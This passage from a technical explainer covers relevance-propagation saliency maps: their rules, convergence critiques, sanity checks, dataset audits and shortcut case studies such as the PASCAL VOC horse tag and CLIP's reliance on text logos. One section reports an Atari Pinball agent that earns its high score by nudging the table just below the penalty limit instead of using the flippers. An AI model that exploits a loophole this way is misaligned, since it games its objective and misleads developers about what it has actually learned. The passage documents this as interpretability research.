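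| Convolutional layers | Gamma, z-plus, or alpha-beta with $\alpha = 2$ | Noise builds up over many layers, and favouring positive contributions suppresses it |
| First layer | Bounded-pixel | Pixel values can be zero or negative |

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses this combination, with the gamma rule in the middle layers, to look for shortcuts. The value of $\gamma$ can also change with depth. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that a larger $\gamma$, especially in the lower layers, makes maps more robust and brings them closer to Shapley values. Shapley values divide a result among inputs by averaging each input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

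The flat rule is an alternative for the first layer or the first few layers. In the cat photograph, using it in more layers changed the map from highlighting the fur pattern to showing only roughly where the cat was.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested composites on ImageNet and Pascal VOC, where people have drawn boxes around the objects. They measured what fraction of the positive relevance fell inside the box. Composites located objects and distinguished between classes better than single rules did.

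This measure assumes that the network bases its predictions on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings with the average colour, and covering the object lowered the class score more on average. Individual classes can still have shortcuts, however. If a network relies on a source tag outside the box, an accurate map scores worse than one that misses the tag. The measure is therefore a poor way to choose rules for finding shortcuts.

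The best combination also depends on the network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* reports that $\alpha = 2$ worked well on CaffeNet, while $\alpha = 1$ was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), the network answered questions about computer-generated scenes, so the researchers knew which objects mattered. According to Samek and colleagues, using z-plus throughout the image part of that network worked better than a composite. They suggest trying z-plus in every hidden layer first on an unfamiliar ReLU network, partly because it has no parameter to tune. However, the main technical objection to LRP applies most strongly to z-plus.

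### The rank-one argument

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) argues that many LRP maps barely depend on the network's later layers, although those layers decide the class. It treats each backward step as multiplication by a matrix. Each column lists the fractions of one neuron's relevance that go to the neurons below. Under the z-plus rule, these fractions are never negative, and each column adds up to 1.

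Suppose a layer has two outputs and two inputs, with the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the outputs are the scores for "horse" and "cow", the horse map gives 70% of its relevance to the first input and the cow map gives 60% to the second. The two maps clearly differ. Now stack several layers with the same matrix:

$$Z^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.61 & 0.52 \\ 0.39 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.583 & 0.556 \\ 0.417 & 0.444 \end{pmatrix}.$$

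After two layers, the cow map already favours the first input, as the horse map does. After ten layers, both maps give 57.1% to the first input and 42.9% to the second.

Real layers have different matrices, but the same thing happens. Let $C$ be the product of the matrices for the layers nearest the pixels. Adding a later layer $Z$ gives $CZ$, and every column of $CZ$ is a weighted average of the columns of $C$. Averaging can only bring the columns closer together. In the limit, all the columns point in the same direction, and the product is a rank-one matrix, which has the form $c\gamma^\top$. For any starting relevance $v$,

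$$c\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\,c.$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the choice of class can only rescale the pattern $c$ or flip its sign. Software usually rescales maps before displaying them, which removes the difference in scale.

The theorem does not guarantee that the columns converge if, for example, two neurons draw on entirely separate inputs. In convolutional layers, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, so convergence across the whole image is slower than in fully connected layers. Convergence still spreads because neighbouring patches overlap.

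The basic rule escapes because its fractions can be negative. Take two neurons that each pass on 2 and −1 times their relevance, as $h_2$ did in the two-pixel network, but with the inputs swapped for the second neuron:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & -13 \\ -13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The maps for the two classes move apart instead of converging. But a score of 1 now produces relevances of 14 and −13. The same build-up of large opposing values makes the basic rule noisy in deep networks.

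The theorem covers the z-plus, bounded-pixel and $w^2$ rules, which produce no negative fractions. It doesn't cover the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$, but Sixt and colleagues found that this rule also converges in practice. In simulations with random matrices, they found that a chain can converge even when its matrices contain some negative entries. They did not analyse the gamma rule, but its convergence should depend on $\gamma$ because the rule lies between the basic rule and z-plus.

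DeepLIFT, a related attribution method that compares each neuron's output with its output on a reference image, also does not converge. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

### How strongly real maps converge

Sixt and colleagues used 200 validation images to test VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on small images. For one photograph, they computed z-plus maps of VGG-16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They scaled both maps to the range 0 to 1 and found that the L1 norm of the difference (the total absolute difference) was only 0.000371.

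They then compared the map for each image's correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging rules and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods.

In a third experiment, Sixt and colleagues traced the loss of information through the layers. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers, propagated it back to the pixels, and repeated this with different random numbers. They then measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. All the methods except the basic rule and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99. For z-plus in the six-layer network, the median was above 0.999999, so the problem isn't confined to very deep networks. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 5$ converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its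 maps were noisier.

Composites partly solve the problem. In VGG-16, the epsilon rule keeps the class information intact through the three fully connected layers, so convergence starts only when relevance reaches the convolutional layers. The resulting maps change with the class, but mainly in the strength of whole regions, while the fine detail within each region stays much the same. A composite map of VGG-16 may therefore show that the corner with the source tag matters more for "horse" than for "cow", but the sharp outlines of the letters are not evidence that the "horse" score depends on their shapes.

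ResNet-50 averages each feature over the whole image before its only fully connected layer. Sixt and colleagues found that composites did not prevent global convergence in this network.

Another remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts a map of all the other classes from the map of the chosen class. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), which introduced the method, found that LRP gave almost identical maps for two classes on VGG-16. With contrastive LRP, the "zebra" map for an image with a zebra marked only the zebra. Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not remove the convergence. If the two original maps are nearly identical, their difference is tiny, and rescaling it for display can make it look larger than it is.

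### Replacing trained weights with random ones

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They used Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing.

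The plain gradient passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code that had exaggerated this failure in the early layers, but their own tests showed that the method's maps do not depend on the last layer.

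After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception v3, gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird, and the absolute values of its scores stayed correlated with the originals. But with the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survived because the method multiplies the gradient by the image, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image. A simple edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures that closely resembled some of the maps.

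Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks had learned nothing general about digits, but their gradient-times-input maps still showed the digit clearly. Someone looking only at such a map could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test z-plus. They treated epsilon LRP as equivalent to gradient times input, which is only approximately right when $\epsilon$ is small. Sixt and colleagues ran the weight test on z-plus and found an SSIM close to 1 even after randomising some of VGG-16's convolutional layers. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) also found that LRP on VGG-16 still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks were randomised.

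### The reply to the randomisation test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped develop LRP, defend it against this test. They point out that LRP does badly when the weights are randomized, but does better than gradient methods at finding the parts of an image that change the prediction when covered. They measured this on 1,000 ImageNet images with three networks.

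One of their explanations is that the test rewards noise. The SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is close to zero too. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would pass with an excellent score. Noisy gradient maps have some of the same advantage.

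Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the top of a network leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, whatever the weights above them. An accurate map should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When they randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so an accurate map should also have stayed similar.

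Even in a network without skip connections, strongly active neurons tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups of neurons of equal size feed the same neuron through random weights, and one group's outputs are ten times as large as the other's. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time, according to a formula from Binder and colleagues.

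They conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. They recommend keeping the signs of the scores, and they cite *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) for the finding that the same method can perform very differently when the model and task change.

This is a good argument against using SSIM to rank methods, but a weaker one against the comparison between classes, because there the network keeps all its trained weights. Shared low-level features may explain some overlap between the cat and spaniel maps, but they hardly justify almost no difference when the two animals look different and the network can tell them apart.

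### Alignment with the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, give another account of why maps survive random weights. They measure how closely a map $R$ resembles the image $x$ by the cosine similarity

$$\alpha(R, x) = \frac{\langle R, x\rangle}{\|R\|\,\|x\|}.$$

This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the one in the alpha-beta rule.

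A ReLU neuron is active only if its weight vector has a positive dot product with the image. When the weights are random and many active neurons' weight vectors are added together, the components perpendicular to the image cancel, leaving a vector that points roughly along the image. Ordinary gradients add some of these vectors and subtract others, which disrupts this alignment. Z-plus and guided backpropagation filter out negative terms, so the sum resembles the image. Zheng and colleagues prove this for a wide network with one hidden layer of random weights, and use a second theorem to explain how alignment in one layer improves alignment in the next.

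On VGG-16, the maps resembled the input image more closely with random weights than with trained ones. With trained weights, the map for a photograph of a bird lost the leaves and branches but kept the bird's edges. Training therefore affects the map, but random weights can also produce one that looks reasonable.

Zheng and colleagues tested their account against the rank-one argument by deleting weights instead of randomising them. They kept only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. They read the rank-one argument as implying that changes to the top layers should make no difference, but the maps lost much of their content. The test isn't decisive, because deleting nearly all the weights leaves many neurons with few or no shared inputs, and the theorem by Sixt and colleagues excludes such cases.

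They also tested whether strongly active neurons determine the map by starting the backward pass from either the most active 10% of a layer's neurons or the least active 10% of those with nonzero activation. The two maps differed when the pass started in the lower layers but were the same when it started in the higher layers. This counts against strong activity as the main cause. The rank-one argument also predicts this result, since a converged map doesn't depend on which neurons the relevance started from.

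Zheng and colleagues interpret these maps as showing what input information the network uses, and they do not treat the values as importance scores. Under this interpretation, a bright source tag shows that the tag reaches many active neurons, but the "horse" score may not depend on it.

### Pixel-flipping

The comparison of rules for local renormalisation layers used a test called pixel-flipping, which deletes pixels from most to least relevant and records the class score after each step. The score should fall quickly if the map is faithful, meaning that it marks what the prediction depends on.

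*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) summarises the fall in one number. If $x^{(i)}$ is the image after $i$ of $I$ steps, the result is

$$A = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\big(f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\big).$$

Suppose an image has a "horse" score of 10. Deleting three patches in one map's order lowers the score to 6, 3 and then 2, so the average drop is $A = (4 + 7 + 8)/3 \approx 6.3$. Using another map's order lowers it to 9, 8 and then 6, so $A \approx 2.3$. The first map better ranks the patches by how much the score depends on them.

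*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) adds a second run that deletes the least relevant regions first. In this run, the score should stay high for as long as possible. The measure is the average gap between the two curves. If the second run on the horse image gives 10, 9 and 8, the gaps are 4, 6 and 6. The average is 4, including the gap of zero before the first deletion.

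*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) compared LRP with sensitivity analysis by replacing 9-by-9-pixel patches with random values, one patch at a time. GoogleNet's scores fell much faster when the patches were replaced in the order given by LRP than in the order given by sensitivity analysis.

The main weakness of deletion is that it creates unnatural images. A horse photograph with a dozen squares of coloured noise is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the patches have removed the evidence for a horse, or because the noise itself disrupts the network. The result also depends on what fills the patches. Binder and colleagues replaced patches with a blurred copy of the same area, which removes texture but keeps the colours. Blurring alters the image less than noise does, but it may leave a large coloured watermark partly intact.

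Another solution is to delete the pixels from the training images as well and train the network again. The new network has been trained on images with gaps, so it no longer loses accuracy just because gaps are unfamiliar. Sixt and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation, and that it failed to separate methods that converge from those that do not, because integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than a random ordering. Retraining also produces a different network, which may not have the shortcut the developer was looking for.

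A good pixel-flipping score doesn't show that a map depends on the class either. Zheng and colleagues attribute the success of z-plus in such tests to the number of active neurons that depend on the highlighted pixels. Deleting these pixels disrupts the prediction, whatever the class. A map for "horse" could therefore score well even if it were identical to the map for "cow".

### Checks to run before trusting a map

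The easiest check is to compute a second map for another class, such as the runner-up. Some overlap is normal, for example when a source tag supports both classes. But if the maps match everywhere, including on the animals, the rules have probably removed the class information. The developer can then use the epsilon rule in more of the upper layers or reduce $\gamma$ in the convolutional layers.

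The next step is to randomise a copy of the network, first only the last layer and then the layers below it as well, and compare its signed maps with the original network's. A map that never changes cannot explain what the network learned. A partial change is harder to interpret, especially in a network with skip connections, so it helps to check how much the class scores changed too. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, since random noise also passes.

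Varying the rule shows whether a suspicious region depends on one setting. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* lists several rules to try. At least one of them should be a rule that doesn't converge, because two composites that both use z-plus in the convolutional layers may agree only because z-plus converges. The basic rule is noisy at the level of single pixels, but summing its relevance over the whole source tag cancels some of the noise. The exact percentage of relevance on the tag shouldn't matter much, since it depends on the rule.

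The final test is to delete the most relevant patches and compare the fall in the score with the fall after deleting the same number of random patches. Deleting patches in the order ranked by an edge detector is a stricter comparison, because it shows whether the map does better than a method that never uses the network. It also helps to repeat the test with a different filling, such as blur instead of the average colour, and to record the scores of other classes. If deleting the source tag lowers "horse" by 4 points and "cow" by 0.2, the map has highlighted something specific to the horse prediction. If both fall by 4, the tag may support both classes, or deleting it may just have damaged the image.

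## When in development to inspect a model, and what inspection has caught

The checks so far apply to a finished model, but a developer can look for shortcuts much earlier. This is useful partly because a shortcut that doesn't show up in validation accuracy may cause no errors until after deployment.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, simulated such a failure with a model that detects manufacturing defects. The model compares a photograph of a new product with photographs of sound ones and treats a large difference as a sign of a defect. Its F1 score, which combines the share of defects it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, averaged 0.92 over five kinds of product. The researchers then replaced the crude method for shrinking the photographs with a better one that smooths fine detail. The F1 score fell to 0.80,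 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%.

The LRP maps contained a clue to this weakness. Most of the relevance fell on the defects, but a noticeable part fell on the background. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues added a step that converts the image into frequencies and back. This leaves the prediction unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to coarse and fine detail separately. The background relevance came mostly from very fine detail, which the better shrinking method removes.

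### Is early inspection cheaper?

The other argument for early inspection is that fixing a shortcut later takes more work and money. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that developers who correct a shortcut in each classifier built on a pretrained model have to repeat the work for every new task. Retraining the pretrained model instead is expensive, and its users may have to wait for the next release.

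Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, make a similar case for checking the data, because one audit covers a dataset and task, while a model check must be repeated for each new model. *Analyzing Classifiers* recommends using relevance maps while collecting data and choosing between models, when a developer can still add images or pick another model.

These arguments are sensible, but none of the three papers measures the time or money involved. Early checks don't replace later ones, because later steps can introduce new shortcuts. For example, one network learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the padding added to make its training images square.

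### Auditing data before training

Drenkow and colleagues describe G-AUDIT, a data audit developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its publication in *npj Digital Medicine*. The audit examines attributes, meaning anything recorded about an image, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph. An attribute can become a shortcut only if it predicts the label and a model can read it from the image, so G-AUDIT measures both.

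Utility measures how much an attribute $A$ reveals about the label $Y$. G-AUDIT bases it on mutual information:

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|A).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(Y|A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose the tile factory has 100 cracked and 100 intact tiles, with a ruler beside 90 of the cracked ones and 10 of the intact ones. If we don't know whether a tile has a ruler beside it, both labels are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If we do know, we can guess the label correctly 90% of the time, and the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.53 bits. G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance and for the number of categories. The calculation needs only a table of labels and attributes.

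Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. G-AUDIT estimates it by training small networks to predict the attribute and testing them on held-out images. The audit therefore requires some training, but not a finished classifier. A batch number in the factory's records might predict cracks perfectly and still be harmless, because nothing in the photograph reveals it.

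When the label affects the image, a network could use the crack to predict that a ruler is present, which would make the ruler seem easier to detect than it is. To prevent this, G-AUDIT can train separate predictors for cracked and intact tiles.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to the task of separating malignant from benign skin lesions in ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs.

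| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Position on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes with the highest risk are properties of the photograph rather than the patient. The networks could identify an image's original height and width even though all images were the same size when the networks received them. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that these attributes are proxies for the camera or the clinic.

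A utility of 0.05 is small on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction. To estimate how much harm it could still do, the researchers gave images an artificial mark that is always detectable and varied how well it predicted the label. They trained a classifier at each level of utility and tested it on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. At the utility of the riskiest real attributes, the AUC (the probability that the classifier scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one) fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since a real camera is harder to detect than the mark and is unlikely to reverse its link with the diagnosis completely.

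An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), used hundreds of trained models to check that the audit identifies attributes that bias them. The audit reliably found almost invisible artefacts.

G-AUDIT's main limitation is that it only checks attributes someone has recorded. ICT&health describes two skin clinics, one of which treated more high-risk patients and often placed rulers in its photographs. The ISIC audit had no attribute for rulers, so it could only have detected them indirectly, for example through the year or the image size. A person also has to judge each result, because a genuine symptom would also score highly on both measures.

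Relevance maps have roughly the opposite strengths. A map can highlight a ruler that nobody recorded, but it can't highlight the use of a better camera, because that doesn't correspond to a particular region of the image.

### Checking a pretrained model with BiLRP

Many developers start from a pretrained network and either fine-tune it (continue training it on their own images) or train a small classifier on top of it. The network turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation, and similar images should get similar representations. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, learned its representations by matching internet images with their accompanying text.

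A network like this has no class score from which LRP could start. BiLRP, which Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced, starts from the similarity of two images instead. If $\phi_m(x)$ is the $m$-th number in the representation of image $x$, the similarity is

$$y(x, x') = \sum_m \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x').$$

In a representation with only two numbers, $\phi_1$ could be twice the strength of a logo and $\phi_2$ the strength of a truck's outline. The first image has a logo of strength 1 and a truck of strength 2, so it is represented as (2, 2). The second has a logo of strength 2 and a truck of strength 1, which gives (4, 1). Their similarity is 2·4 + 2·1 = 10, and 8 of that comes from the logos.

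Those 8 points depend on both logos. Removing the logo from the second image lowers the similarity to 2, even though the logo in the first image hasn't changed. BiLRP therefore assigns relevance to pairs of features, one from each image.

In a deep network, BiLRP first computes an ordinary LRP map of every $\phi_m$ for both images. It then multiplies the relevance of each pixel $i$ in one image by that of each pixel $i'$ in the other, and adds up the products:

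$$R_{ii'} = \sum_m R_i^{(m)}(x)\; R_{i'}^{(m)}(x').$$

In ReLU networks without biases, the relevances of all pairs of pixels, one from each image, add up to the similarity between the two images. Two 224-by-224-pixel images have about 2.5 billion such pairs, so Kauffmann and colleagues combined the pixels into patches and drew lines between the pairs of patches that contributed most.

An earlier version of *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) applied BiLRP to CLIP and three other pretrained models. Much of the similarity CLIP computed between two photographs of garbage trucks came from a text logo in the lower left corner of both. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching altered versions of the same image, relied on the truck itself. On photographs of fish that also showed people, all three of these models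 responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish, and CLIP responded mainly to faces.

To measure the effect on later tasks, the researchers trained simple classifiers on each representation to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. They tested the truck classifiers on images that all had a logo and the fish classifiers on a balanced set of images that all contained people.

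| Pretrained model | Trucks | Trucks, all with a logo | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck results support the BiLRP maps well, because the logo hurt the one model that the maps had shown relying on text. The maps need this support because BiLRP is built from ordinary LRP maps and inherits their problems, including the convergence that Sixt and colleagues found in ResNet-50, which all these models use. The fish results are less clear. The ordinary network also lost two points, so the images with people may be harder.

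The study's medical example had more serious errors. Kauffmann and colleagues used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two sources. All 2,597 images from the US National Institutes of Health were negative, while a collection on GitHub supplied 342 positive and 193 negative images. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It got every test image from the National Institutes of Health right, but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative GitHub test images (40%).

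BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of positive X-rays as similar largely because both had text printed on them. Kauffmann and colleagues blame this text for the false positives. Their explanation is plausible, but the error rates alone don't prove it, because every positive training image came from GitHub and any feature that distinguishes the two collections could have caused the same errors.

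The shortcuts probably come from how these models learn. Text in an image makes it much easier to match the image to a caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins match different crops of one photograph, and a person in the middle appears in most of the crops. If the shortcuts do come from this learning, checking only the truck or X-ray data would miss part of the problem.

BIFOLD, the researchers' institute, calls such pretrained models a "single point of failure" in its summary, *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*. Kauffmann and colleagues also tried to repair CLIP by removing the channels in an early layer that respond most to text, and accuracy on trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. This is some evidence for fixing the pretrained model, but they report this result for only one task, so it doesn't show that a single repair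 would help many classifiers. It is also harder to decide what counts as a shortcut before the final task is known, since someone building a classifier for road signs, for example, would want CLIP to read text.

### Following relevance during training

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to track what networks learned as they trained on the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and knocks out bricks from above. Each network receives the last four frames and predicts the future reward for each possible action. The relevance maps explain the highest of these predictions.

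The researchers trained the network six times from scratch and saved a copy after each of 200 training stages. They then recorded a game played by a fully trained network and computed relevance maps for all the copies on the same frames, 500 from early in the game and 500 from late in it. Using the same frames made the maps comparable and included positions with a tunnel, which the early copies would rarely have reached in their own games.

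For the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, they calculated

$$r = \frac{\text{relevance on the object}}{\text{relevance in the whole frame}} \cdot \frac{\text{area of the frame}}{\text{area of the object}}.$$

If the tunnel covers 2% of the frame and has 6% of the relevance, $r$ is 3. Dividing by area prevents large objects from seeming important just because of their size.

The ball gained relevance first, before the network could play even moderately well, and the paddle followed a few stages later. The tunnel began to gain relevance after about 40 to 50 stages and levelled off around stage 80. Sensitivity maps of the same networks did not show the change in strategy, because they gave no weight to the tunnel.

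The researchers also trained a smaller network with one fully connected layer instead of two. It quickly came to rely on the ball and the paddle but never on the tunnel, and it returned only about three out of four balls. Results like these can give a developer some idea of whether a weak network fails to detect the objects or fails to plan with them.

These maps use the z-plus rule in the hidden layers and may depend little on the later layers, so some of the changes could reflect what the early layers were learning.

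The tunnel is a legitimate strategy, so the Breakout study shows that relevance can be tracked during training, but not that tracking it catches shortcuts. The same calculation would work for an image classifier, but the developer would need to know which part of the image to measure. For example, a developer who suspects a source tag could record the tag's relative relevance at each stage and stop training if it starts to climb.

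### The horse images and the source tag

The best-known shortcut found with LRP was in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. *Analyzing Classifiers* reported it in 2015, and Lapuschkin and colleagues later examined it in more detail.

The classifier with the shortcut used Fisher vectors, a technique related to the bag-of-words method. This technique describes many small regions of an image, measures how they differ from 256 typical patterns, and combines the results into one long list of numbers. A linear model then computes a score for each of 20 classes. The researchers compared this classifier with a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC.

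On horses, the two models performed almost equally well. Their average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks the images that contain a horse above those that don't, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. Over all 20 classes, the network did much better, with 72.12% against 59.99%.

In the relevance maps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated on a small source tag in the lower left corner. Averaging the maps of many horse images showed the same bright corner, because the tag was usually in the same place. The researchers then checked the photographs and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse images.

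They then cut the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow. The classifier had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it detected one in the edited version.

Researchers dispute what the original watermark map proves, but the edited images are strong evidence on their own that the tag could decide a prediction. A few examples can't show how often it did. The tag can't explain the classifier's whole score on horses, since about 80% of the horse images had no tag. Many of the untagged images came from riding competitions, and the maps also highlighted hurdles.

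Lapuschkin and colleagues give two reasons why only one of the models relied on the tag. The Fisher vector classifier divides each image into several areas and describes each one separately, which makes it easy to learn that something in the lower left corner means "horse". The network had already been trained on many animal images from ImageNet, including zebras and sorrel horses, so it had better features. Because the two models differed in both design and training data, the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

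The same classifier recognised boats mostly by the water at the bottom of the picture. Boats that covered part of the water received negative relevance. In a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the classifier found strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane", while the network found evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck.

To compare all 20 classes, the researchers used the object boxes in PASCAL VOC:

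$$\mu = \frac{\text{average positive relevance per pixel outside the box}}{\text{average positive relevance per pixel inside the box}}.$$

A high value means that the model relies heavily on the object's surroundings. The Fisher vector classifier had especially high values for boats and aeroplanes. The network's values were mostly lower, except for classes such as chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often appear together. The measure can help identify a class worth inspecting, but someone still has to look at the maps to see whether the relevance is on water, a hurdle or a source tag.

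### A loophole in Atari Pinball

Lapuschkin and colleagues also inspected a network that plays Atari Video Pinball better than people do. Its relevance maps highlighted the ball and the scoring areas but never the flippers, which a human player uses to keep the ball in play. The network instead steered the ball by nudging the table.

The network first moved the pinball through a switch on the right four times to earn a bonus. Relevance on the icons at the bottom of the screen suggests the network used them to keep count. It then moved the ball to the left side and sent it through another switch repeatedly. The game penalises players who nudge too much, but the network stayed just below the limit. On a real pinball table, the same strategy would probably end the game quickly.

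The problem came from a strategy the network found that works in the simulated game but not in the real one, rather than from a confounder in a set of labelled images. The network's high score did not reveal it. Anyone watching could have noticed the nudging, but the maps also showed that the network was ignoring the flippers altogether, which is harder to tell from watching it play.

### Known biases in tissue images

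The horse tag was a surprise, so finding it doesn't establish how reliably relevance maps reveal shortcuts. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) studied biases they already knew about. They trained versions of GoogleNet to find cancer in small patches of stained tissue, then computed relevance maps using the epsilon rule in the last layer and the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers.

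One bias came from the way experts had labelled 2,116 patches of breast tissue. Each label described only the cell in the centre. The researchers strengthened this bias by not shifting the patches during training. The maps showed relevance concentrated in the centre, and the network sometimes missed cancer cells elsewhere. A second network, trained on random crops, spread its relevance more evenly, and its AUC was 5% higher.

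In another test, researchers replaced a 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner of every cancer patch with a single colour similar to the stain. The square covered 0.06% of the patch and was sometimes hardly visible. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images with the same mark, and its maps highlighted the corner instead of the cells. A map of one patch was enough to reveal the problem, although a perfect score on a difficult medical task should have made a developer suspicious anyway.

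They also trained a network on skin cancer images without examples of necrosis, or dead tissue. An expert might leave these out because they don't help distinguish cancer from healthy tissue. The network then mistook large areas of dead tissue for cancer. On five larger images, about half of the dead regions had positive relevance on average. The problem was a gap in the training data rather than a shortcut, but the maps showed which tissue was missing.

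Hägele and colleagues knew what to look for in all three tests. The results show that high-resolution maps can make these biases visible, but they don't show that a developer who didn't know about them would notice or understand them.

The study also found a problem that the researchers had not planted. A pathologist marked 8,486 cells and other structures in images of skin, breast and lung tissue so the researchers could check whether relevance fell on cancer cells. The skin model did worse than the others. In two of its five images, it gave a little positive relevance to immune cells that had moved into the tumour. Without those two images, its AUC for finding cancer cells rose to 94%. Immune cells could become a shortcut because they often appear alongside a tumour, and the researchers needed the pathologist's labels to tell them apart from the cancer.

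## Screening a whole dataset by clustering relevance maps

Hägele and colleagues could recognise a bias from one map because they already knew about it. A developer who doesn't know what to look for has to read many maps, and the shortcut may affect only a few images. If 1% of the photographs in a set have a source tag, a random sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing none of them. The developer would have to read about 300 maps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would then have to realise that it is part of a pattern. Reading every map is hardly practical, since 10,000 maps at five seconds each take about 14 hours.

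Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) for this problem. It groups similar relevance maps from many images, so a person only has to look at a few examples from each group. Ideally, each group corresponds to one strategy the model uses to recognise the class.

### How the maps become groups

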